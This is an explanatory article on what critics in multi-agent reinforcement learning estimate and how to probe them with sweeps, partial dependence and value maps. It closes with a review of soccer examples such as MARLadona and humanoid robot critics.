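# Interpreting learned value functions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

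## What does a critic estimate when several agents learn together?

Reinforcement learning methods train a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn at once in the same setting, for example as players in a simulated soccer match. Many of these methods train both a policy, which picks the actions, and a critic, a neural network that helps the policy learn by predicting how much reward will follow from a given situation. Some researchers also examine trained critics for evidence of what the agents have learned. How much they can learn from a critic depends first on what its predictions refer to.

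### Reward, return and value

The *agent* is the learning program, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. In soccer, it consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and every player. An agent often receives only part of the state, called its *observation*. At each step, the agent's *policy* selects an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*. *MARLadona* (Li, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated soccer robots whose action is five numbers, three that steer the robot and two that direct a kick. Their main reward is 100 points for scoring a goal and minus 100 for conceding one.

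The *return* is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end. Entering the lower exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0, only the last step into that exit has any value. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the return, so from the middle cell a step away from the lower exit has the same value as a step towards it. With γ = 0.9, the best move has a value of 1 in the cell next to the lower exit, 0.9 one cell back and 0.81 two cells back, so an agent that moves towards higher values takes the shortest route.

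The *value function* V(s) gives the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy from then on. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance, including the policy's own randomness, might produce. The *action-value* Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whether or not its policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

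A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage averages to zero over the actions the policy takes in a given state, so a positive advantage means that an action is better than the policy's average there. All of these quantities depend on the policy as well as the state. For example, a clear run at the goalkeeper is worth more to a good finisher than to a poor one.

### The Markov game

For several agents the standard model is the *Markov game*. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function for each agent, and γ. All agents choose at the same moment, and the next state depends on the whole joint action. Their policies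 taken together form the joint policy π, and agent i's value is

Vᵢ(s) = E[ Rᵢ(0) + γRᵢ(1) + γ²Rᵢ(2) + … ], starting in s, with every agent following π

where Rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t. The action-value Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) fixes the first joint action and leaves the rest to π.

This looks almost the same as the formula for one agent, but the expectation now also covers everything the co-players will do. The game of Chicken, which Murphy uses for another purpose, gives a simple example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. If both stay, both get 0; if both swerve, both get 6; if only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Against an opponent who stays on course 10% of the time, staying is worth 6.3 on average and swerving 5.6. Against an opponent who stays half the time, staying is worth 3.5 and swerving 4. The better action therefore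 depends on how the opponent behaves, even though the rewards are the same in both cases.

In a cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, in a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, and mixed games have elements of both. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) treats soccer as a mixed game in which each player has its own reward and observation. Li and colleagues mix rewards even within one team. Team-mates share the points for goals and a small penalty when the ball leaves the field, but the penalty for a collision applies only to the player who collides with someone. Critics can therefore correctly estimate different values for two team-mates in the same state.

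### How a critic learns, and what it is for

A critic is an estimate of a value function, fitted to experience. In the advantage actor-critic algorithm, which Murphy sets out line by line, the policy is called the *actor*. One round of learning runs as follows.

1. In state s the actor picks an action. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
2. The critic predicts a value for each of the two states, V(s) and V(s′).
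3. The algorithm forms a target, r + γV(s′). If the game ended at this step, the target is r alone.
4. It computes the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
5. It adjusts the critic's weights so that V(s) moves towards the target. It adjusts the actor's weights so that the action becomes more likely if δ was positive and less likely if δ was negative.

Suppose a player completes a pass, the critic's prediction is 20 before the pass and 30 after it, no reward arrives, and γ is 0.99. The target is 29.7, so δ is 9.7. The update raises the critic's prediction for the earlier state. It also raises the probability of that pass, using δ as a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

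The target includes a prediction by the same critic, which is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping lets the critic learn before the game is over, and it spreads value backwards from the places where reward arrives. In Murphy's worked run of the corridor (with Q-learning, which bootstraps in a similar way), the first episode gives a value only to the last move before the exit. The second adds 0.9 for the move before that, and the third adds 0.81 for the one before that. A critic's value for a quiet position in midfield therefore depends on a long chain of its own earlier predictions. Waiting for the end of the game and using the actual return instead removes the bias from bootstrapping but adds a lot of noise, so many algorithms blend the two methods.

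An actor-critic agent normally has no use for its critic once training ends. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the critic "is removed or ignored at execution time", so deleting it would not change how the agent plays. A Q-learning agent has no separate actor. It computes Q for each available action and takes the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves during training, so changing its Q-values can change what it does. An interpreter should know which kind of agent they are studying before connecting a value to a choice. Murphy notes, however, that designers commonly build the actor and critic as one network with two outputs. The critic's output may then be unused during play while the layers beneath it still help choose actions.

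### When the co-players keep changing

In step 5 every agent's policy changes slightly, which changes the joint policy that defines every agent's value. The critic therefore has to estimate a value that changes while it learns. This also happens with a single agent, so Murphy recommends letting the critic learn faster than the actor. With several agents, the value also changes as the other agents learn. Under *independent learning*, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats these changing co-players as part of its environment. Murphy shows that policies trained in parallel this way may never settle.

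In competitive games, agents usually train by *self-play*, against current or past copies of themselves. Li and colleagues store up to eight past policies and draw the opposing team's policies from that store. They add the learning team's current policy whenever the team's average win rate against its opponents reaches 75%. The critic's inputs include the opponents' positions but not which policy controls them. Its best possible output is therefore an average over the opponents that were in the store, weighted by how often each appeared in positions like the current one.

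The reward can also change during training. Li and colleagues add guidance rewards early in training, for instance for moving the ball towards the goal, and remove them permanently the first time the team reaches the 75% mark. This changes the correct value of most states, even though nothing about the pitch or the players has changed. Critics saved before and after the switch therefore estimate different returns, and someone comparing them can easily mistake this difference for a change of strategy.

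### Independent and centralised critics

Critics also differ in their inputs. An independent critic receives only its own agent's observations, so its estimates average over everything the agent cannot observe. A centralised critic receives information from all the agents. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the basic arrangement for a team with one shared reward, in which a single critic takes in every agent's history of observations and actions, and its error signal updates each agent's separate actor. When rewards differ, one critic's value estimate cannot fit all the agents, so the MADDPG algorithm (2017), which also covers competitive games, gives each agent its own centralised critic.

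This is the most familiar form of *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, such as the full state or the other agents' actions. After training, each agent acts on its own observation. Q-learning for teams has a version too, in which the team's value breaks down into one term per agent, and each agent uses its own term to choose actions.

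Amato stresses a point that is easy to get wrong. The centralised critic estimates the value of the *decentralised* policies. Say the ball carrier cannot see an unmarked team-mate behind it, and the critic can. The correct value does not rise as though the pass were on its way, because the carrier's policy has no means of responding to a player outside its observation. A high number from a well-informed critic is a forecast about less well-informed players. (Some popular designs also build in an error, Amato argues, by giving the critic the true state in place of the agents' histories.)

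A reader cannot tell from the label alone what a particular critic was given. Amato knows of no formal definition of the approach, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it a design principle. Li and colleagues adopt it, but their critic receives the same list of observations as the actor, arranged from one player's point of view, without the noise they add for the actor. It estimates that player's return.

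### Output, return and intention

A statement about a critic may refer to the critic's output, the return that would actually follow, or the agent's intention, meaning the outcome that the agent's behaviour is organised to bring about. A hypothetical soccer situation shows how these three can differ.

For example, in a three-a-side game where a goal by either team is worth 100 points, Blue 1 might have the ball at midfield while Blue 2 runs up the right. The last red defender has drifted out to the touchline, leaving the goal open. Given this state from Blue 1's perspective, the critic outputs 60. If an experimenter restarts the game from exactly this state a thousand times, lets all six policies play on, and gets an average return of 35, the critic's estimate is 25 too high. The opponents during training were perhaps slower to recover from this kind of mistake.

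The experimenter then looks at Blue 1's actions and finds that it passes to Blue 2 in nearly every replay. When the experimenter puts the defender back in front of the goal, Blue 1 passes to Blue 2 just as often. The open goal raises both the critic's output and the true return, but it doesn't change Blue 1's behaviour. The output of 60 is therefore not a sign that Blue 1 was going for the open goal, and an output of 35 wouldn't have been either, even though it would have been perfectly accurate.

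The true return depends on who is playing. Li and colleagues tested their team against HELIOS, a hand-scripted program that has won six world titles in simulated robot soccer. If HELIOS controlled the red team, the thousand replays would give a different average, which the critic was not trained to predict.

Published readings do not always distinguish a critic's output from the agents' intentions. Li and colleagues write that the blue areas on maps of their critic's output show "where the agents want themselves and the ball to be". They infer intention directly from the output, and that inference needs an argument.

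### Why read a critic at all

The practical reasons for interpreting a critic are much the same as for any trained network. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, begin with debugging. An agent may have learned to rely on a coincidence in its training games, and its designers would like to discover this before it plays a game without the coincidence. Other uses are specific to multi-agent systems, such as finding out which agents play similar roles or how much each contributes to the result. They also want interpretability to help automate the oversight of systems with many interacting agents, whose joint behaviour is hard to follow from outside. A critic is attractive for these purposes because it summarises a whole situation as one number in units of reward.

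Poupart and colleagues call interpretability "anecdotal" in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning, citing six works, while the single-agent literature grows every year. The six are citations in a position paper, not a complete count. The work they describe uses Shapley values (a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff) to measure each agent's contribution, compares how much the agents' policies differ, distils policies into simpler models, or builds agents that predict human-readable concepts. These approaches do not include plotting a critic's output over the field. Poupart and colleagues propose applying methods from image and language models to trained agents, but they warn that such methods can produce illusions and that no ground-truth explanations exist to check them against.

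*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) summarises what trained teams do, and reports experiments in four domains and user studies in which the explanations improved people's performance. *MACIE* (2025) combines causal models with Shapley values to credit individual agents. Selmonaj and colleagues look for signs of cooperation in the policies, using a measure that does not involve the value function. As of July 2026, *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) still described methods for finding the important inputs as typically limited, in multi-agent work, to explaining one decision at a time. Critics remain a side interest even in the much larger single-agent literature. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain an agent's policy, a particular sequence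 of play, or a particular action, with no category for value estimates.

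## How do you probe a critic by moving one thing and holding the rest fixed?

We can't read from a trained critic's weights how it arrives at its output. One way to learn which parts of a situation matter is to change one part, hold the rest fixed and record how the output changes. Repeating this over a range of values is called a *sweep*. Sweeping the position of a player or the ball across a field produces a *value map*, a picture of the field in which the colour at each location shows the critic's output with the player or ball placed there. In a sweep, the critic evaluates a series of frozen moments, most of which never occurred in any game.

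### The procedure

1. Freeze the critic. Load one saved version and switch off all learning, including any running averages that the network uses to scale its inputs.
2. Pick a recorded state, meaning everything the simulator stored about one moment of a game.
3. Pick a variable, such as the position of one player along the pitch.
4. Build a grid of values for that variable.
5. Write each grid value into the state in turn, and recompute every critic input that depends on it.
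6. Run the critic on the new inputs and store its output.
7. Plot the outputs against the grid, and mark the value that the variable had in the recorded state.

Li and colleagues made their soccer maps by moving a player or the ball over an 80-by-80 grid. Each map requires 6,400 evaluations of the network, which take much less computation than simulating 6,400 games.

The starting state can also be artificial. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small humanoid robots to play one-against-one soccer. For one sweep, they set up a position with the robot in the centre of the pitch facing the opponent's goal, the ball 10 cm in front of it and the opponent 1.5 m to the side. The geometry is easy to read, but the experimenter also has to make up every other input, including the angles of this robot's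 20 joints at each of the last five time steps. A recorded state includes joint angles that actually occurred together.

The variable can also be the agent's inventory. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied a single agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. They started with an empty inventory and added wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe, one after another, while holding everything else fixed. The critic's output generally fell as the inventory grew. They explain that the game rewards each achievement only once, so an agent that already has tools has less reward left to collect.

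### Two agents in a corridor

A very small game is enough to show how a sweep can mislead. Two agents share a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. At each step an agent can move one cell or stay where it is, and the agents can pass each other. When agent 1 is on cell 5 and agent 2 is on cell 1, the game pays the team a reward of 1 and ends. Both agents walk straight to their cells, and whichever arrives first waits. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the delay is the number of steps still needed by the agent with further to go. If x₁ and x₂ are the agents' cells, then

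V(x₁, x₂) = 0.9^max(|x₁ − 5|, |x₂ − 1|)

The finishing position is zero steps from the reward, so its value is 1. Suppose the critic has learned this function exactly, so that any odd results are not due to critic error. Each row below is one sweep of agent 1, with agent 2 held on the cell given at the left.

| Agent 2 held on | Agent 1 on cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
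| Cell 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cell 3 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cell 4 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Cell 5 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Average | 0.656 | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.819 |

Suppose the recorded state has agent 2 on cell 3. The value rises until agent 1 reaches cell 3 and then stays at 0.81, because agent 2 still needs two steps to reach cell 5 and the team gains nothing if agent 1 gets there first. Someone who had only this curve couldn't tell that agent 1 has to reach cell 5, and might reasonably conclude that any of the last three cells will do. With a real critic, small errors would break the tie between those cells and could put the peak of the map on cell 3.

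With agent 2 already on cell 1, the same sweep reaches a peak value of 1 at agent 1's target. With agent 2 on cell 5, the curve is flat because agent 1 can reach its target from anywhere in the four steps that agent 2 needs. All three curves come from the same critic, and all are correct. A value map for one agent therefore depends on where the experimenter held the others, so a caption is incomplete without those positions.

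### Individual curves and their average

Statisticians run the same procedure on ordinary prediction models. The curve from one recorded state is an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve, a tool that Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. Another name for it, which *midr* (2025) uses, is a *ceteris paribus* curve, from the Latin for "other things equal". Write z for the variable that moves, cⱼ for everything else in recorded state j, and V̂ for the critic's output. The curve for state j is

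V̂ⱼ(z) = V̂(z, cⱼ)

The average of these curves over n recorded states is the *partial dependence*, which comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*:

V̄(z) = (1/n) · [ V̂(z, c₁) + V̂(z, c₂) + … + V̂(z, cₙ) ]

The last row of the table is the partial dependence for the corridor, which averages the five individual curves with agent 2 on each cell equally often. None of those curves has the same shape as the average. The average rises at every step, although four of the five curves have a plateau. Its steps also get smaller towards cell 5, from 0.058 to 0.020, whereas they get larger in the row with agent 2 on cell 1.

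Averaging can also hide an effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome that rises with one variable when a third variable is positive and falls just as steeply when it is negative. The partial dependence was nearly flat, as if the variable didn't matter, while the individual curves all sloped clearly up or down. They found the same thing in data from a trial of two treatments for depression. Their model predicted no difference between the treatments on average, but for individual patients it predicted differences of up to 3 points either way on the trial's scale. It generally favoured cognitive therapy for married patients and medication for unmarried ones. A soccer critic could easily behave like this. Moving a player to the left wing might raise the value when the ball is on the left and lower it when the ball is on the right, so an average over many games would show little effect.

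Friedman noted that the average fully describes the influence of z if the function is a sum, or a product, of one part that depends only on z and another that depends only on the other variables. The corridor's value has neither form because its exponent contains a maximum. As a check, he suggested computing the curve for a few randomly chosen states and comparing those curves with the average.

The average also depends on which states go into it. Suppose an experimenter records ten states from the corridor, six with agent 2 still on cell 5 and one with it on each of the other cells. With the same critic and game, the partial dependence then climbs only from 0.656 to 0.738, compared with 0.819 before.

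The agents' positions also tend to be correlated. If every game starts with agent 1 on cell 1 and agent 2 on cell 5, the agents advance at the same pace, so agent 2 is on cell 2 whenever agent 1 is on cell 4. Averaging the values of the recorded states for each of agent 1's cells gives 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Much of that rise is due to agent 2, which gets closer to its own target at the same time. Partial dependence avoids this by combining each cell for agent 1 with every recorded cell for agent 2, which is why Friedman averages that way. However, 20 of the 25 combinations never occurred in play, and a trained critic may be badly wrong on these off-support states. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) warns that both kinds of plot may mislead when inputs are correlated, and *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable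 Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds displays of variable pairs to make strong correlations visible.

It therefore helps to draw the individual curves along with the average. With hundreds of states, the curves become a tangle, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. Subtracting from each curve its value at one reference point makes the shapes easier to compare, and colouring the curves by a second variable can show what separates them, as colouring by marital status did in the depression trial. The experimenter can also reduce the curves to a few quantiles or a band but, as *Beyond Additive Decompositions* points out, then has to justify that choice.

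### Moving two things at once

In the corridor, the effect of moving agent 1 depends on where agent 2 is. This is an *interaction*, and the direct way to find one is to sweep both variables and evaluate every combination. To measure it, compare the effect of a move under two conditions:

[ V(z′, w′) − V(z, w′) ] − [ V(z′, w) − V(z, w) ]

Here z and z′ are two values of the first variable, and w and w′ are two values of the second. Moving agent 1 from cell 3 to cell 5 adds 0.19 when agent 2 is on cell 1 and nothing when agent 2 is on cell 3, so the interaction is 0.19. Moving agent 1 from cell 1 to cell 3 adds 0.154 in both cases, so the interaction is zero. If the variables never interact, all the individual curves are parallel. In the table, the rows for cells 1 and 3 rise by the same amount up to cell 3 and then separate, which is where the two agents' positions begin to interact.

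A value map over a pitch is a two-variable sweep, because it varies a player's position along and across the pitch. It can show that these two coordinates interact, but not how the player's position interacts with a team-mate's. That requires moving both players, which makes four variables. At 80 values each, they have about 41 million combinations, which can't be drawn on a page. One practical solution is to pick a few positions for the team-mate and draw a map for each. Another is to pick one coordinate for each player and average over the remaining inputs, which gives a two-way partial dependence. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, recommends this for revealing interactions. Friedman used it on a model that predicts the titanium content of garnets from other chemicals. Gallium made hardly any difference to the prediction when zirconium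 was at its lowest, but its effect grew as zirconium increased.

Four evaluations are enough to test whether two variables interact when each is either present or absent. Naderi and colleagues took states from Crafter and made four versions of each, with and without a diamond nearby and with and without the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make the pickaxe, since a diamond would then be worth something even without one. The critic usually gave its highest value to the version with both. This is consistent with an interaction but doesn't establish one, because a critic that added a fixed amount for each item would also value the pair most. The difference of differences, which is how much more a diamond adds with a pickaxe than without one, separates the two cases. Their study of water comes closer to measuring this kind of difference,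 because it compared how much adding water to the surroundings raised the critic's output for an agent low on water and health and for one with plenty of either or both.

A frozen critic always returns the same output for the same input, so curves that aren't parallel show an interaction in the critic. The game itself may not contain that interaction, because a network can learn spurious ones from a limited sample of play. For ordinary prediction models, Goldstein and colleagues suggest hiding the real plot among 19 others, made by refitting the model to artificial data with no interaction. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is probably more than noise. This method is hard to apply to a critic, because the critic would have to be retrained many times and its training data depend on its own earlier predictions.

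### Inputs that have to move together

Step 5 of the procedure is trivial in the corridor, where an agent's position is a single input, but in soccer it is the step where mistakes are most likely.

Haarnoja and colleagues use inputs measured relative to the robot, and the robot's own position isn't among them. In their hand-built position, the ball is at (0.1, 0), the opponent at (0, 1.5), the opponent's goal at (2.5, 0) and the robot's own goal at (−2.5, 0), in metres ahead of the robot and to its left. To move the robot 1 m back and 0.5 m to the left, an experimenter has to change these to (1.1, −0.5), (1, 1), (3.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). Changing only the ball's coordinates would move the ball and leave the robot where it was. Turning the robot on the spot also changes all of these pairs, along with the velocities, which use the same frame.

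Velocities cause a different problem, because the system calculates them from successive positions, which are 0.025 seconds apart at 40 steps a second. If an experimenter moves the opponent by 1 metre and recalculates its velocity from its unchanged previous position, the result is 40 metres per second, for a robot that walks at about 0.6. Moving the opponent's previous positions by the same metre keeps its velocity unchanged. The sweep then shows what the critic would output if the opponent had been making the same movement a metre away. To vary the velocity itself, the experimenter keeps the current position fixed and changes any past positions among the inputs to fit the new velocity.

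Li and colleagues' critic receives past positions for team-mates and opponents, so moving one of them means moving its whole recent track. The critic also receives only the nearest players, three in training and five in larger games. As a sweep moves a player across the pitch, one player can replace another in the inputs, which may produce a sharp edge in the map that has nothing to do with soccer. This can't happen in the two-against-two game they plotted, which has only three other players. They write in the caption that they varied the positions "while keeping the other observations fixed". It's hard to know exactly what that involved, because their table of inputs lists most positions in the frame of the pitch, but they write in the text that all observations are transformed into the player's own perspective. Anyone who wants to repeat the sweep can check the public code.

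Some centralised critics take the concatenated observations of all agents as input, so moving one player changes both that player's observation and the entries about it in everyone else's. *Policy Distillation and Value Matching in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the order of these observations is often fixed. The critic's output may therefore change when two identical team-mates swap places, even though the swap makes no difference to the game. Trying a few such swaps before a sweep gives a rough idea of how large a difference on the map must be to be meaningful.

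A sweep also can't vary something that the critic doesn't receive. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a guessing game in which two agents each observe a random bit and then choose a bit. The team gets 10 if both choices match the other agent's observation, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. If both agents guess at random, the correct value for an independent critic, which receives only one agent's observation and choice, is always 0. A centralised critic receives both agents' observations and choices and can output 10, 0 or −10, so changing the other agent's observation changes its output. The independent critic has no such input to change, but the other agent's observation still affects the reward, and the critic's value averages over it.

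### Which action to supply

A critic that estimates V needs only the state, but one that estimates Q also needs an action, which the experimenter has to supply at every grid point. This is usually the action the agent's policy would take there. *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for a single-agent task on a grid of 100 by 100 points. If the policy is random, averaging Q over several actions sampled from it estimates V. For a Q-learning agent, the natural choice is the highest Q at each point.

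Keeping the action from the recorded state gives a different curve. Suppose that in the recorded state, agent 1 is waiting on cell 5 with the action "stay" while agent 2 walks from cell 3. If the experimenter moves agent 1 along the corridor and keeps supplying "stay", agent 1 wastes a step wherever it isn't yet on its target. The curve becomes 0.590, 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.81, instead of 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81. The plateau now begins at cell 4, although the agents and the game are the same. The new curve is also correct, but it measures the value of waiting one step at each location and then playing normally.

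MADDPG's critics take every agent's action as input, so a probe has to set those actions as well as the state. Moving one player changes what the others observe, and so may change what they would do. An experimenter who keeps the others' recorded actions assumes that they don't react to the move for one step. To avoid that assumption, the experimenter has to rerun each policy on its new observation. *Taming Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Estimator Variance Reduction* (2022) describes a critic that takes the state and the other agents' actions, then averages its values over actions sampled from those agents' policies to remove the dependence on any particular actions. An experimenter can average the same way at each point in a sweep.

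Haarnoja and colleagues' critic needs an action and a number that identifies the opponent's policy. They added the number because the agent trained by self-play against saved copies from different stages. A map of this critic's values therefore applies to one opponent, unless the experimenter averages over the numbers. When describing their maps, they do not state which action or opponent number they used. An experimenter could also vary only the opponent number to see how the value of the same position changes from weak opponents to strong ones.

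### Drawing the map

Suppose a figure shows the corridor in two panels, one with agent 2 on cell 3 and the other with agent 2 on cell 1. If the plotting software fits the colours to each panel separately, the brightest colour stands for 0.81 in one panel and 1 in the other, and the two peaks look equally good. The distortion is worse where the values barely vary. With agent 2 on cell 5, the true curve is flat at 0.656, but a trained critic might output anything between 0.654 and 0.658. On its own colour scale, that panel would run from the darkest colour to the brightest, and these small errors would look like a strong pattern. Friedman warned readers about this in the caption to his garnet plots, which have different vertical scales.

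Panels meant to be compared should share one numbered colour scale. If the shared scale hides a small but real pattern, a second figure can show each panel's difference from its own average, as long as the caption explains this. Relating the colour range to the rewards also helps. In Li and colleagues' game a goal is worth 100 points, so a map that spans 2 points from darkest to brightest covers a range of about a fiftieth of the reward for a goal.

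Smoothing can add false detail between grid points. With agent 2 on cell 2, a sweep over cells 1, 3 and 5 joined by straight lines would show the value rising from cell 3 to cell 5, although it stops rising at cell 4. The axes can also mislead. When Haarnoja and colleagues varied the ball's velocity, they plotted each velocity at the point the ball would reach after one second. The plot looks like a pitch with bright and dark regions, so a reader who skips the caption will probably take it for a map of where the ball is. In fact, the ball was 10 cm in front of the robot in every evaluation.

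## What have value maps shown in soccer?

Researchers have drawn value maps for simulated soccer teams, walking robots and professional players. Simulated and robotic teams have a critic from their own training. For professionals, researchers instead fit a value model to match recordings, and the players never used this model.

### The MARLadona team

Li and colleagues at ETH Zürich presented MARLadona at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2025. Its players are cylinders that move around a simulated pitch, and a game ends with a goal or after 30 seconds. Computing power limited training to at most three players a side. Typical team play appeared after about four hours of training on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. The policies that Li and colleagues evaluated had trained for about 21 hours.

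The players needed the guidance rewards at first, because without them they never learned to reach the ball. Keeping the rewards throughout training hurt the team, which played decently but won only 12 and drew 5 of 100 games against the standard version. The standard version drops the rewards partway through training, so its critic ends up estimating a return that consists almost entirely of goals.

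The number of players varies, so Li and colleagues use an *entity encoder* that accepts any number of neighbours. It joins each neighbour's data to the player's own observation and turns the result into 16 features, using the same small network for every neighbour. For each feature, it keeps only the largest value among the team-mates and the largest among the opponents. A maximum doesn't depend on order, so swapping two team-mates in the input doesn't change the encoder's output. However, Li and colleagues describe the encoder as part of the actor and don't describe the critic's layers, so the critic may not have this property.

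In three-against-three games, the team won 66.8% of its matches against HELIOS, drew 4.2% and lost 29%, averaged over starts with the ball deep in the team's own half, in the centre and in the opponents' half. HELIOS normally runs in a different simulator. Li and colleagues copied that simulator's movement and kicking rules as closely as they could, but the change of simulator may explain some of the margin. Against a simple scripted team, their team won about 80%, drew 16% and lost 4%. The same policy can play eleven against eleven, although the players often bunch together and sometimes stall the game. The team plays well, but its win rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the critic, which isn't used during play.

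### Four maps of one pass

The main figure shows four maps of a single moment, during a pass in a two-against-two game between copies of the same policy. Two maps show the values with one blue player placed at different points on the pitch, and the other two do the same for the ball, one from each blue player's perspective. On the maps, blue marks high values, which Li and colleagues read as a sign of what the agents want. In the player maps, they see intended positioning and a decision about who takes the ball. In the ball maps, they see a blue funnel that marks chances to pass and score. They note that the two ball maps are nearly identical and attribute this to the team's common objective.

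The reward function almost guarantees this similarity between team-mates' ball maps. Once the guidance rewards are gone, the 1-point collision penalty is the only reward that can differ between team-mates. From any state they also face the same possible futures, so their expected returns can differ only because of collisions. Two accurate ball maps would therefore be nearly identical whatever strategy the team played, even if the team-mates ignored each other. The similarity is still a useful check on the critic, because the critic computed the two maps from different inputs.

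The same check would work for the players' maps, which differ because each one moves a different player. If an experimenter moved Blue 1 and evaluated the critic from both players' perspectives, the two results should again be nearly the same. A large difference would mean that at least one of them is wrong.

The critic's output is higher when the ball is in the funnel, but attributing this to a chance to pass is an inference. A team that never passed would also benefit from having the ball in front of the opponents' goal, so its map could contain a similar shape. Moving the team-mate and redrawing the map would help distinguish the two explanations, because a funnel caused by the chance to pass should shift with the player who would receive the ball.

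The ball's velocity is a separate input, which also makes the maps harder to interpret. If the sweep held velocity fixed, every point on the ball maps represents a ball moving as it did during the recorded pass. A high value at a point may then mean that a ball moving in that direction from there would soon reach a good position. A second map with a stationary ball would show how much of the funnel depends on the ball already moving.

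Past positions are less of a problem for these maps than for maps that move a neighbour, because these maps move only the player or the ball, and the network receives only the current position of each. A new position could conflict with an old track only if the network stores the neighbours' tracks relative to the player. Li and colleagues don't give the number of past steps, and it can't be worked out from the layer sizes. The encoder takes in 27 numbers. The player's own observation should account for 18 of them, but the remaining 9 isn't a multiple of the four numbers that describe one position.

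We can't tell from one moment how typical these patterns are. Li and colleagues report no measurement based on the maps, such as how often players move towards higher values. Their overview figure contains one more ball map, from a five-against-five game, but they don't interpret it, and the critic never trained on teams of that size. A good case to examine would be one of the weaknesses they list, that players often drift aimlessly when the opponents have the ball far away. If the critic's map for such a moment had a clear peak and the players didn't approach it, peaks would be a poor guide to where players go.

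### One robot against another

In a 2024 *Science Robotics* paper on humanoid robots, Haarnoja and colleagues present four maps of the critic's output and connect two of them to a separate behavioural test.

The first map varies the ball's velocity in the hand-built position. Values are high when the ball is heading for the opponent's goal or would stay near the robot. The second map varies the opponent's position and keeps the robot and ball in place. Values are much lower when the opponent stands between the ball and the goal. Both patterns make sense in soccer, but the text doesn't compare either with the robot's behaviour.

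In one of their experiments, a real robot faced an opponent that stood still halfway between it and the ball. The robot walked around the opponent in all 10 trials and scored in 9. When the opponent stood off to one side, the robot scored in 13 of 14 trials. This experiment doesn't test the second map, because the opponent blocked the robot's way to the ball, whereas the map's low values are for an opponent who blocks the ball's way to the goal.

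The third and fourth maps show how value changes with the robot's own position. In the third, the opponent is far from the ball, and values rise fairly directly towards a peak where the robot can shoot. Values are low around the opponent, which Haarnoja and colleagues attribute to a penalty in the reward function for interfering with the opponent. Someone who didn't know about this penalty could easily mistake the low values for a sign that keeping away is good tactics. In the fourth, the opponent is close to the ball, and ridges of high value appear between the ball and the robot's own goal, where the robot could block a shot.

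The matching test took place in simulation. In 10 trials, a motionless opponent started with the ball, and each time the robot first walked to the path between the ball and its own goal, then turned to approach the ball. In 10 control trials, the opponent started away from the ball, and the robot went straight to the ball. Moving the opponent changed the map and the robot's route in corresponding ways. This is better evidence than a map of one moment because the comparison could have shown no such change.

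It doesn't show that the values are accurate, though. During training, the actor learned to favour actions that the critic gave high values, so some agreement between them is likely even if all the values are too high. The only training opponents were an untrained player and the first quarter of the agent's saved copies, so the same positions might be worth less against a stronger opponent. The critic was also trained only in simulation. When the robot had 10 seconds to get up and score, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the critic's values wouldn't account for it.

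### Maps from real robot matches

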